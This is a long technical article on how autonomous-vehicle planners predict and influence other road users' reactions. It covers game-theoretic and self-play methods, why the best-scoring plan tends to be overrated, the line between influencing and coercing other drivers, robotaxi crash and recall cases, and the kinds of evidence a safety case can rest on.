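A car approaching a merge has to choose among the available manoeuvres using an imperfect forecast of how other drivers will react, but it doesn't have to work out what would have happened in some past episode. The method of choosing also matters, because a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic.

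### The planning loop

Most planners that use predicted reactions generate several possible manoeuvres, predict how other road users would respond to each, score the results and choose the best. The car carries out only the first moments of the chosen plan before the planner repeats the process with new observations.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, built a typical example. Their program combines ten target speeds, from a standstill to the speed limit, with up to three lane choices, which gives 10 to 30 candidate paths of five seconds each. For each candidate, a network predicts three possible futures for the surrounding road users and the probability of each. The program then adds up a cost c from the candidate's speed, harsh movements, distance to other vehicles and predicted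 collisions. Candidate i gets this probability:

P(i) = e^(−cᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−cⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights in the cost until the path closest to the one the recorded car took gets a high probability. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a driver wants from their actions.

Giving the network the recorded car's future path made its forecasts about 10% more accurate. As with earlier conditional models, this does not show that it correctly predicts reactions to paths the car did not take. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that recordings cannot show exactly how other road users would have reacted to a different plan in the same scene. They rely on the network to generalise from similar scenes in which the recorded car behaved differently. They judged the planner mainly by how closely its choices matched recorded driving.

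### The car as leader

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the fixed list of candidates with two nested optimisations. Let u_R be the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, u_H the human driver's, and R_R and R_H the rewards that each tries to maximise. Then:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

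u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The first line is the human's best response to a given plan. The second is the plan that is best for the car once the human has responded. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

The planner improves its plan in small steps, so it needs to know how a small change would affect the car's reward, both directly and through the human:

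dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor is the human's predicted reaction, which follows from the human's reward:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the only choices are the human's speed h and the self-driving car's speed r. The human is following the car and wants to drive at 20 metres per second, but gives equal weight to matching the car's speed, so R_H = −(h − 20)² − (h − r)². The second derivative of R_H with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative with respect to h and r is 2, which gives a reaction of dh/dr = 0.5. If the car slows by 2 metres per second, the planner predicts that the human will slow by 1 metre per second.

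The researchers estimated the human's reward from one person's driving in a simulator. They also assumed that the human knows the car's actual plan, reasoning that people can extrapolate a few moments ahead. The modelled driver can therefore respond to moves the car has not yet made, much as in the forecasts that leak information from the future.

Ten people then drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. When the self-driving car's reward included slowing the human down, it merged in front of them, and they drove significantly slower than in the comparison runs. When the reward included moving the human to one side, the car blocked two lanes and people moved over as intended. At a junction, it backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first. People generally changed their behaviour in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted. The study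 shows that a car can deliberately influence drivers, at least in a simulator where crashes cannot hurt anyone, but not that the planner can predict the strength of a reaction well enough for a tight merge.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that this planner is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles. They also reward the car for learning about the other driver. At a junction, the car inches forward to find out whether the other driver will let it through. This identifies the driver's style or attentiveness better than passive observation does.

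### When both sides adapt

Game-theoretic planners usually drop the assumption that the car leads. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. A merge can have more than one, as in this invented example, where the first number in each cell is the car's reward and the second is the other driver's:

| | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps going |
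|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 3, 2 | −100, −100 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The car merging while the other driver yields is one equilibrium, and the car waiting while the other driver keeps going is another. A leader-follower planner always chooses the first, because it models the other driver as yielding once the car has committed. But if the other driver also expects to lead, neither gives way and they crash.

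One way to find an equilibrium is iterated best response. The program guesses the other driver's path, finds the car's best plan for that path, and then recalculates the other driver's best response to the plan. It repeats the last two steps until neither the path nor the plan changes. In the table, the result depends on the first guess. The car merges if the program first assumes that the other driver will yield, and waits if it first assumes that the other driver will keep going.

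*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) uses this method to plan the next few moments in detail and adds a longer-term strategy. At each step of the short-term calculation, it treats the human's reaction to the car's action, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, as roughly zero. In a merging test where the autonomous car started behind a human-driven one, the car overtook but never merged when it used only the short-term planner. Adding the longer-term strategy allowed it to overtake and merge in front.

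*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) defends the simpler leader-follower model because it avoids the difficult task of computing equilibria. But even that model requires a lot of computation in heavier traffic. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) therefore has each self-driving car consider its influence on only one human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed.

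### How INTERACT limits its own optimism

The INTERACT planner (Distelzweig and colleagues, September 2026) is based on the assumption that other road users respond more to the car's general intention than to its exact path. A forecast of their reactions to one quick lane change should then also hold for slight variations of it.

The program combines paths along the current and neighbouring lanes with five speed profiles each, then selects five very different plans, called anchors. For each anchor, the traffic model SMART predicts how others will move while the ego vehicle follows that plan. The program then refines each anchor over ten rounds. In each round it tries 24 variations, keeps the best six and centres the next round on them. In total, it scores up to 1,200 plans using only five forecasts.

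A variation that moves too far from its anchor may no longer produce the predicted reactions. The refinement therefore maximises the following, where S is the driving score:

J = S − λ × (average distance in metres from the anchor)

With the standard λ of 0.1, a plan that strays from the anchor by an average of one metre has to score at least 0.1 higher to be worth choosing. Distelzweig and colleagues drop the penalty if the anchor leads to a predicted collision, because the car then has to leave it. In those cases, the forecast may no longer fit the path the car takes.

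They compared INTERACT with two versions of BIBeR, an earlier planner by several of the same researchers that uses iterated best response, and with PDM-Closed, which assumes that everybody else keeps a constant speed. BIBeR-CV first filters its candidates using constant-speed forecasts, and only then considers reactions. The scores are from closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, and higher is better:

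| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | Test14-random | interPlan | interPlan lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 91.63 | 41.88 | 61.55 |
| BIBeR | 89.79 | 79.57 | 90.92 | 55.59 | 81.17 |
| BIBeR-CV | 92.75 | 83.00 | 93.01 | 60.05 | 84.53 |
| INTERACT | 93.18 | 85.28 | 92.48 | 58.29 | 89.07 |

Planning with predicted reactions helped most in lane changes. PDM-Closed scored low on Test14-hard partly because that test consists of the scenes where PDM-Closed had done worst.

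To test whether conditioning on the ego path helped, the researchers had SMART forecast the traffic without the anchor. On Test14-hard, the score rose by 0.14, so conditioning brought no benefit. In the lane-change scenes, the score fell by 4.36 because the car made less progress, while the collision and safe-distance measures did not change. Conditioning therefore made the car more efficient in these scenes, but no safer. With only 30 such scenes, a few could account for much of the difference.

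In all these tests, the other drivers follow a version of the intelligent driver model, which brakes for any vehicle directly ahead. A planner may therefore score well even if it overestimates how readily real drivers give way.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose that a planner compares ten ways to merge, and that the other driver would yield to each with a probability of 0.70. The planner's estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten estimates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

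0.70 + 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.85

The planner picks that plan, for which the estimated chance that the other driver won't yield is 15%, but the real chance is 30%. The error comes from choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of yielding, since a plan is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high. This happens even though each forecast is unbiased on its own. With 100 plans, the estimated chance of not yielding for the chosen plan would be about 5%.

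Similar plans usually have similar errors, which reduces the effect. If all ten plans share three quarters of the error variance, the expected estimate for the chosen plan is about 0.78. But shared errors can themselves be harmful. A hidden confounder can make every merge look safer than it is, and selection then adds to that error.

INTERACT probably shows the same effect in practice. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty for leaving the anchor, progress on Test14-hard rose by 4.0 points, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3. In the 30 lane-change scenes, that score fell by 6.7, equivalent to two scenes. The search had probably found plans that looked good only because the forecast no longer applied to them.

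### Remedies and what they cost

A planner can subtract a penalty from each plan's estimate in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, as in the example with ten plans, the penalty lowers the forecast but doesn't change which plan wins. The penalty helps when some plans are much less familiar than others. Suppose a familiar merge has a known yield probability of 0.70, while an unusual one has a true probability of 0.60 and an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.10. Without a penalty, the planner wrongly chooses the unusual merge in 16% of cases. Subtracting one standard deviation cuts this to 2%. But if the unusual merge is better, with a true probability of 0.80, the same penalty reduces the chance of choosing it from 84% to 50%.

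The planner also needs an estimate of how uncertain its forecasts are. If the margin it allows for that uncertainty is too large, it has no options left, as in BranchDrive.

*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty of this kind for agents that deal with people. Sun and colleagues tested it on conversations between language models, not on driving, but a driving planner has to solve a similar problem. A model trained on ordinary behaviour predicts what follows when an ordinary person acts, while a planner may take the same action for different reasons. They assume that others respond only to what they can perceive, so predictions of those responses remain valid whatever the planner's private reasons are.

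The planner's own state of mind after the exchange may still be unlike any ordinary person's. They therefore add a requirement, where s is the current situation, a the action and s̃ the predicted outcome, including the planner's own state of mind:

P(s̃ | s, a) / P([s̃] | [s], a) ≥ ρ

The square brackets mean that the planner's private thoughts are left out. The ratio is the share of ordinary people in the same outward situation who would end up in the same state of mind as the planner, and the prediction counts only if that share is at least ρ. In driving, this requirement would miss a merge that no ordinary driver would attempt, because the ratio takes the action as given. Sun and colleagues dropped the requirement to simplify their experiment, so their results don't show whether the requirement helps.

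An optional extension, also not part of the reported experiment, lowers the value of outcomes predicted with less confidence. The planner replaces an outcome's value V with cV + (1 − c)V_min, where c is the confidence in the prediction (from 0 to 1) and V_min is the worst possible value. For example, if V_min is 0, an outcome worth 10 with a confidence of 0.6 counts as 6.

On 90 difficult social tasks, SocialDreamer scored 4.49 out of 10 for achieving its goal, compared with 3.44 for a language model that answered directly. It reached a deal in 35 of 45 bargaining cases, compared with 17 for an earlier method that predicted a single outcome. It did so partly by conceding more, and it scored lower on financial benefit than both the direct language model and the earlier method. Its goal score fell to 4.21 without its method for updating beliefs about the other party, and to 3.93 when it also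 stopped predicting responses explicitly. Predicting responses therefore seems useful, though the other party and the judge were language models too.

A stricter remedy is to plan for the worst plausible reaction. This protects against overestimating other drivers' courtesy, but in dense traffic it makes the car as timid as if it expected no cooperation. Partial versions cause less of this timidity. BIBeR-CV rejects plans that look unsafe if nobody reacts, and it outscored plain BIBeR on all five tests in the table. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, another planner, CoPlanner, uses one cautious forecast for the near future and considers different reactions only further ahead.

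A self-driving car can keep a fallback manoeuvre available throughout a merge. It moves towards the lane line, checks whether the gap is opening, and returns to its lane if not. A wrong forecast then delays the merge by a few seconds instead of causing a crash. But the car needs space to abort, which it lacks at the end of a ramp. It also has to start earlier and give up some gaps that a committed driver would take. The fallback itself depends on a forecast, because another vehicle may have moved into the space the car left.

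### Learning reactions through self-play

Some researchers argue that a driving policy doesn't need an explicit model of reactions. In self-play, the policy learns by trial and error in simulated traffic where copies of itself control the other vehicles. It learns how others react by trying manoeuvres itself, so its experience consists of interventions and the usual hidden confounder is absent.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. A single network of six million parameters controlled all of them and drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. Each road user received its own mixture of rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying rules. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove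 against the traffic. When controlling one road user, the network could not see the others' goals or rewards, so it had to cope with not knowing their intentions.

Without any human driving data, the policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three benchmarks. In Waymax, one of these, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of the collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulation, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents.

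These figures are weak evidence of how well the policy drives among people. In the long simulation, the other drivers were copies of the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe two of the benchmarks as tests among recorded human drivers, but they also explain that versions of the intelligent driver model control the other vehicles. In Waymax, those vehicles follow the recorded paths, but a formula sets their speed.

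Later results are mixed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software did not reach the same performance. *TerraZero* (2026) also trains without human demonstrations. Its policy scored higher than INTERACT on Val14 (94.19 against 93.18) and on the usual 80 interPlan scenes (70.87 against 58.29), but lower on the full set of 335 (71.31 against 79.11). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images and reports that they also work on real-world images after light adaptation.

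The main objection, from *SPACeR* (2025), is that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. Copies of a policy can develop conventions that no human follows. For example, if every copy squeezes through narrow gaps and relies on the others to do the same, the copies may rarely crash into one another, but a human driver wouldn't know the convention.

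Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured part of this problem. They first trained a small imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving. During self-play, they then penalised the policy for giving low probability to actions that the imitator would choose. The table shows the results of log replay in 10,000 recorded scenes:

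| Policy | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

The policy trained only by self-play tended to rush. It finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for policies also trained on human data, and its collisions were more often severe. Adding a small amount of human driving data made the policy drive more considerately, but it also left the road more often. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the at-fault rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

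Log replay can show whether the policy's driving is compatible with what the recorded drivers did, but not whether the policy predicts how they would react to its moves. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested it among rule-based drivers and leave open how well the results would apply to real roads. Self-play gives a policy valid evidence about how its actions affect other drivers, but only for the simulated drivers it trained with.

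### When influence becomes coercion

A planner that can predict reactions can also exploit them. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car finds out how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that driver wants to go fast, the car slows down until they move into a gap in the next lane. One strategy in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* is to tailgate the human driver so that they change lanes. These manoeuvres work largely because the other driver wants to avoid a crash.

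In the nested optimisation of Sadigh and colleagues, the human's reward is used only to predict what the human will do. The car's own reward doesn't include the human's delay unless its designers add it. Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, criticise this as the selfish case and add a factor that sets how much the car weighs the other driver's reward. They tested six settings with 21 people in a simulator, where the car and the human had to merge into each other's lanes. Both merged faster when the car balanced the two rewards. But each needed the other's cooperation in that task, and a driver who gains nothing from letting the car in may still lose time.

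A useful test for coercion is what happens if the other driver refuses to yield. If the self-driving car edges over but can still return to its lane, the other driver has a choice, and the manoeuvre is a request. If the other driver must brake or crash, the car has coerced them, even if they brake in time. By this standard, a fallback manoeuvre protects the other driver's freedom to refuse as well as their safety. Right of way also matters, since it is unfair to push in ahead of someone with priority but not to take one's turn at a four-way stop.

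Whether it is acceptable to influence other drivers may also depend on the purpose. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* uses influence to arrange traffic more efficiently, which could benefit everyone on the road. But drivers who have to brake to improve traffic flow have not agreed to be influenced, and neither have drivers whose reactions a car is testing.

A car that always gives way delays the people behind it and may invite other drivers to take advantage. TRL, a British transport research organisation, ran a simulator trial with 60 participants to study whether drivers change their behaviour around automated vehicles that they know to be cautious and law-abiding. Drivers who learn that automated cars always yield could start cutting in front of them more often, while drivers who learn that the cars push in may leave more room or try to block them. Either change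 would make a model trained on drivers' earlier reactions less accurate as more of these cars joined the traffic.

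## Crashes, recalls and standoffs in which a reaction was misjudged

Evidence of misjudged reactions on public roads comes mainly from crash reports, recalls and videos taken by passers-by. In the United States, companies report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate and press for a recall. For driving software, a recall is often just a public notice about a fault that an update has already fixed. The companies write these notices and rarely describe their prediction models, so it is often unclear why a prediction was wrong.

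### A bus that did not give way

On 14 February 2016, a self-driving Lexus operated by Google was about to turn right off El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The right-hand lane had room for two lines of traffic, so the car had moved towards the kerb to let others pass, a behaviour Google had added only weeks earlier. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. The car stopped, waited for several vehicles to pass, then began to angle back towards the middle of the lane and hit the side of a passing bus.

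According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016) by Waymo, then a Google project, the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay where it was.

*Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report that Google filed with the state. The car was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph, and they touched about three seconds after the test driver saw the bus. In three seconds, a bus at that speed covers about 20 metres and the car less than 3, so the bus driver had little movement to notice.

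The gap between the bus and the vehicle in front also suggested that the bus driver was not making room. Pritchard (2016) reports in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* that this gap was not much more than a car length. A driver who means to let somebody in usually lets the gap grow.

The crash injured nobody. Google studied thousands of variations of it in a simulator and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This corrects the average forecast for large vehicles, but not the forecast for a particular driver who hasn't noticed the car. Google did not say whether the original forecast came from a programmed rule or from recorded driving, so a hidden confounder like the one in the earlier merge example is possible but unproven.

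### Braking and the vehicle behind

General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise and Amazon's Zoox both recalled software that made their cars brake hard without good reason, creating a risk that vehicles behind would hit them.

Zoox described two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, the software misjudged a cyclist alongside and braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the vehicle. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left of the Zoox vehicle to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision with the motorcyclist and braked hard, which helped cause the motorcycle to hit the vehicle from behind.

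How hard a car brakes can determine whether the vehicle behind hits it. In an invented example, a motorcycle follows 10 metres behind a car, both travelling at 15 m/s. The rider takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 7 metres. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the motorcycle hits it after about 2.2 seconds, while travelling 6 m/s faster than the car.

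A planner that accounts only for what is ahead would rate both stops as safe. One that models the rider as keeping a steady speed would predict a crash in both cases, and might not brake at all. A planner has to predict how the rider will respond to the braking to tell the two stops apart.

NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users such as cyclists and motorcyclists, three of whom were injured. Zoox updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless vehicles in November 2024.

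NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) covers a larger case, with 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise vehicles. It finds that the vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. That is about one crash per 760 events, but the events include every stop harder than a certain threshold, even justified ones.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible causes of the unexpected braking:

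- The software mispredicted the path of somebody following closely.
- The sensors became less precise because that person was so close.
- The software reacted wrongly to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the person behind.

Only the first cause is an error in predicting what the road user behind would do, and neither Cruise nor NHTSA attributed individual crashes to these causes. It is unclear from both companies' filings whether the planner considered how people behind would respond to its braking. Cruise's remedy was a series of updates to perception, prediction and planning.

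NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* (2026) closes a four-year investigation into "phantom braking" in Teslas, in which cars with driver assistance switched on slowed suddenly for no visible reason. It reports about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the distance to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. Drivers could also override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has no driver to do this. The crash rates for Tesla and Cruise are not comparable, because the Tesla figures come largely from complaints and the Cruise figures from measured deceleration.

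### Paths misjudged whatever the car did

Some forecasts are wrong for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle's influence. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear along, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. A correct passive forecast would have been good enough here. Cruise had introduced the fault in a January software release and fixed it two days after the crash.

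In two other crashes, the wrong forecast may have been related to the ego vehicle. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas met a car creeping out of a driveway. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and could plan its own path around that prediction. The other car stopped, and the two collided. Zoox's analysis showed that the problem arose only above 40 mph, so the company kept its driverless vehicles off faster roads until it had released an update.

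Zoox does not say why the other driver stopped. If the driver had always meant to wait at the edge of the road, the software only misjudged a path. But people who creep out of a driveway usually stop because they see somebody coming. If this driver did too, the robotaxi's approach caused the stop, and the software failed to predict that the driver would yield, which would be the opposite of the error in Mountain View.

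The Cruise crash of June 2022 is even harder to classify. A driverless car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) states that the software predicted the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. But the oncoming car then left its lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

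The lane was good evidence of a right turn, but the speed was evidence against it. Taking a corner with a 15-metre radius at 40 mph needs about twice the sideways grip of ordinary tyres, so the driver would first have had to brake hard. Cruise doesn't explain how the software weighed the two cues.

If the other driver had intended to go straight all along, the software misjudged the car's path, and braking left the Cruise car in its way. If the driver swerved out of the lane because the Cruise car had stopped ahead, the braking changed the other car's path. Cruise reports that the other car changed direction after the braking, which fits both explanations. Cruise stopped making unprotected left turns until it had updated the software, and says the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. It also reports that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560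 driverless unprotected left turns.

### Automated cars waiting on each other

In October 2026, a passer-by in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab stuck in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) presents it as the first such encounter between three companies' cars on film. The most detailed account, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relies on the passer-by, who reported that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way. After repeated moves back and forth, the cars were still stuck.

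凤凰网 blames the standoff on cars from different companies having no way to negotiate who goes first, whereas people use eye contact and gestures. This is plausible, but a video doesn't show what any of the cars predicted. Each may have been waiting for another to yield, or a car may have had no room to reverse. No company has published a forecast or log from the scene that would settle the cause.

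Two cars can get stuck even if both are willing to give way. Suppose they meet in a narrow street and run identical software that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Both reverse, both see a clear road, and both drive forward again. If each instead reverses with a probability of one half, exactly one reverses in half of all attempts, so the chance of clearing the street within five attempts is 97%. The three cars in Austin ran different software, so their positions were not exactly symmetrical, but each company would have had to predict the behaviour of systems whose rules it didn't know.

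Other cases from 2026 look similar but may have different causes:

- In Austin, a Cybercab ended up boxed in between two Waymos. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, cites the Cybercab's passenger, who said that one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and stopped head-on while the other came up behind. By this account, the standoff began with an error in choosing a lane.
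- In San Francisco, 23 Waymos queued behind a van. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, attributes this to a double solid line, which the cars would not cross to get past. If so, the problem was a traffic rule. Cars that share one driving policy will tend to make the same decision, so each arrival makes the queue longer.
- A woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light and finally called the police, according to Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*. From outside, a car that is waiting for another car looks the same as one with a software fault.

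### How common such failures are

Many failures of automated cars do not depend on how other people react. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) describes two Waymo recalls. In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could fail to avoid standing water. In June, it recalled 3,871 because some could drive into closed construction zones at speed, either by failing to recognise the closure or by wrongly giving priority to avoiding another hazard. Water and traffic cones do not respond to a car, so a better model of reactions would not have prevented these failures. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke.

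The Waymo recalls cover far more vehicles than the 80 in Cruise's recall over the left turn, mostly because Waymo's fleet was larger. A recall covers every vehicle with the affected software.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. These comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so they include any in which a Waymo misjudged another road user's reaction, but they do not show how many of the 185 those were.

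The figures cover one company in five metropolitan areas. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The figures provide little evidence about Zoox or Tesla, and they exclude standoffs without a crash.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that, over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Drivers at junctions often have to judge whether somebody will yield, so this is encouraging, but obeying red lights and paying constant attention would also reduce such crashes.

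Rear-end collisions make up a large share of the remaining crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study of Californian reports from September 2014 to March 2017, which found that in most crashes another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually while the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped. Some of these cars were probably waiting at a light. Others may have stopped when the driver behind didn't expect it, and the two cases can't be told apart from speed at impact.

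A high share also doesn't mean a high rate. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 20 of them another vehicle hits theirs from behind. If automated cars have 20 crashes over the same distance, including 10 of this type, the share rises from 20% to 50% although the number has halved. To find out whether unexpected braking adds rear-end crashes, researchers need to compare automated cars' rate of this type of crash per mile with that of human drivers on similar roads.

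### Fault and causal contribution

Fault is a judgement about whether somebody broke a rule or took too little care. Causal contribution depends on the but-for test described earlier, which several parties can meet for the same crash, including some who did nothing wrong.

After the left-turn crash, the police found the other driver "most at fault" for speeding in a lane reserved for turning. If Cruise is right that its updated software would have avoided the collision, the Cruise car's behaviour was also a cause. Cruise doesn't explain in its filing how it reached that conclusion. If Cruise replayed the other car's recorded path, and that driver had swerved because the Cruise car stopped, the conclusion could be wrong.

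Google accepted some responsibility for the bus crash because "if our car hadn't moved there wouldn't have been a collision". The transit agency concluded that its driver was not responsible, and an independent adjuster had not yet determined liability when Pritchard reported on the case. Google was comparing the software's decision to pull out with staying put, and by that comparison the decision caused the crash. But the test driver also expected the bus to yield and might well have pulled out at the same moment, so the software's decision may have made no difference compared with having the test driver at the wheel.

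The difference between blame and causation is clearest in hard braking. People often blame the driver behind in a rear-end collision for following too closely, but NHTSA looked at whether the automated vehicles had contributed. Zoox told the agency that, in its preliminary view, the braking was neither a defect nor an unreasonable risk, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) identifies eight collisions that may be related to the braking fault, compared with NHTSA's ten, and records that Cruise disagreed with the agency's conclusion. Cruise also argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if that is true, the braking could still have caused the crashes in question.

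The choice of measure therefore affects how safe a car appears. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for drivers in general. Liability claims depend partly on who is to blame. If a Waymo brakes without good reason, is hit from behind, and insurers hold the other driver liable, the crash may not count against Waymo in this measure, but it would count in a crash rate that ignores fault.

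Developers must also choose whether to count only at-fault collisions when they train or score a driving policy. If they do, the policy is not rewarded for braking more gently when a motorcycle is close behind. In self-play tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, a fault-based score would leave out about two thirds of the collisions involving the policy trained with 30 minutes of human driving.

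## Safety evidence for learned driving policies

Before a company lets a car drive without anyone at the wheel, it has to argue that the car will cope with people who react to it. Engineers call this argument a safety case: a set of claims about the vehicle, with the evidence and reasoning for each. Nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it merges safely, so the case for a learned policy depends on tests and on actual driving. Each kind of evidence answers a different question about a merge:

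| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Scores on recorded data | Does the policy choose and predict what happened when humans merged? |
| Log replay | Would the policy's path have been safe if everyone else had moved exactly as recorded? |
| Reactive simulation | What happens if the policy merges among the simulator's drivers? |
| Closed-course trials | Can the real car handle a situation that testers have staged? |
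| Supervised driving | What happens on public roads when a person can take over? |
| Driverless miles | How often does the car crash on its usual roads when nobody on board can take over? |

A policy that relies on a misleading cue can still score well on recorded data. Log replay is adequate for checking whether the car stops for a parked lorry, but in a merge it can produce both false crashes and false successes. Reactive simulation can test how other drivers respond to the car, but its results apply only to the simulator until somebody compares the simulated drivers with real people.

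Simulated reactions matter less when another driver has already caused the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes, where it had to respond to another road user's high-risk behaviour. Across 16 conflicts, the system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver watching the road. The result is good evidence about emergency responses but does not cover conflicts that the car starts by pushing into a gap.

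On a closed course, testers can order a merge that would be unacceptable in traffic, so the trial is a true intervention. But a professional driver told to brake at a marked spot isn't deciding whether to yield, and volunteers who do decide know they are in a test. Closed-course trials are therefore better evidence about braking, sensors and the ability to abort a merge than about other people's willingness to make room.

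Supervised driving involves real road users, but takeovers hide some of the outcomes. Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 merges and the other driver fails to yield in 40. The safety driver takes over in 30 of these, leaving 10 failures among 970 uninterrupted merges, so the failure rate appears to be about 1% instead of 4%. Counting every takeover as a failure could overstate the rate, because safety drivers also step in when nothing would have happened. Simulating each episode without the takeover requires simulating other road users' reactions, which may be inaccurate. A visible person at the wheel may also change what others do, for instance if a pedestrian takes a glance from the safety driver as permission to cross.

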